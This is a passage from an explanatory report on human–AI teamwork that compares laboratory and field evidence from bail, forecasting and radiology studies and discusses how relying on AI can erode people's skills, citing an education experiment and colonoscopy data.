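| City bail records | Not recorded | Estimated | Known for released defendants |
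| Sales forecasts | Not recorded | Measured | Measured |
| MASAI | Measured, two readers | Not tested | Measured |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Measured, two readers | Measured | Measured, by a rule |

The field and laboratory results agree where they measure the same thing. Most judges who could override an algorithm did worse than the algorithm, as most people did in experiments with a stronger AI. These judges' missing solo scores don't matter, because a team that does worse than the AI alone can't have beaten both members. It isn't known whether the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm also did better than they would have without it, or whether the planners at the three companies where adjustments helped did. In MASAI, as is usual in laboratory studies, people did better with an AI than without one.

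Laboratory and field results differ on how AI compares with radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review that scored both on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfectly separating women with cancer from those without. AI scored 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 in laboratory reading studies. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings of ordinary screening cases, the two performed about equally well. Radiologists may read more carefully when real patients depend on them, or the way researchers confirm cancers may favour the radiologists. If AI's lead is smaller in practice, a radiologist has more to add than the laboratory results suggest.

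### What people can do after the help ends

Most of the pooled laboratory results came from single sessions, which can't show whether working with an AI changes what people can do months later.

In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, Heydari (2026) argues that an evaluation should also count the lasting effects of working with an AI on people's skills and habits. One of Heydari's main examples is a field experiment in education by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it, but did worse than a control group once they no longer had it. An evaluation based only on the assisted scores would have missed this harm. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance based on teachers' advice, largely avoided it.

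The evidence on doctors is weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% after. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or working conditions could also explain the drop.

Even if the AI caused the whole drop, using it could still be worthwhile. In two randomised trials, AI raised adenoma detection by 9 and 14 percentage points. If doctors gain that much with the AI and lose 6 points whenever it is unavailable, the AI improves average detection as long as it is available for more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different clinics and the gain with AI might shrink as doctors lose skill.

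A fall in a person's skill can also make an AI look more useful than it is. Heydari gives an example in which a person's score without AI falls from 80 to 70 while their score with it falls from 90 to 85. The AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15, although both scores have fallen. Comparing the team with its better member limits this error. If the AI alone scores 75 throughout, the complementarity effect is 10 points both times, since the baseline falls only from 80 to 75. But the team's score has still fallen from 90 to 85, so an organisation should track the team's actual loss over time as well as its lead over the baseline.

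Testing people without the AI shows what they can do now, but not what they would have learned if they had never used it. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison group that keeps working without the AI, as in the education experiment. They also need to distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. If an AI is rarely wrong, people may stop checking its answers even though they could still find the mistakes. Heydari suggests that rewards or clearer responsibility may restore effort, whereas regaining lost skill may require practice.

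A score without AI can also miss changes in which cases a person gets right. In one of Heydari's simulations, two ways of learning leave people with the same unaided accuracy of 68%, but one group is better at the cases the AI gets wrong. That group can correct more of the AI's errors, so the best way to divide the work between person and AI differs between the two groups. An organisation that tests its staff without the AI should therefore include cases the AI is known to get wrong and report the results on them separately.
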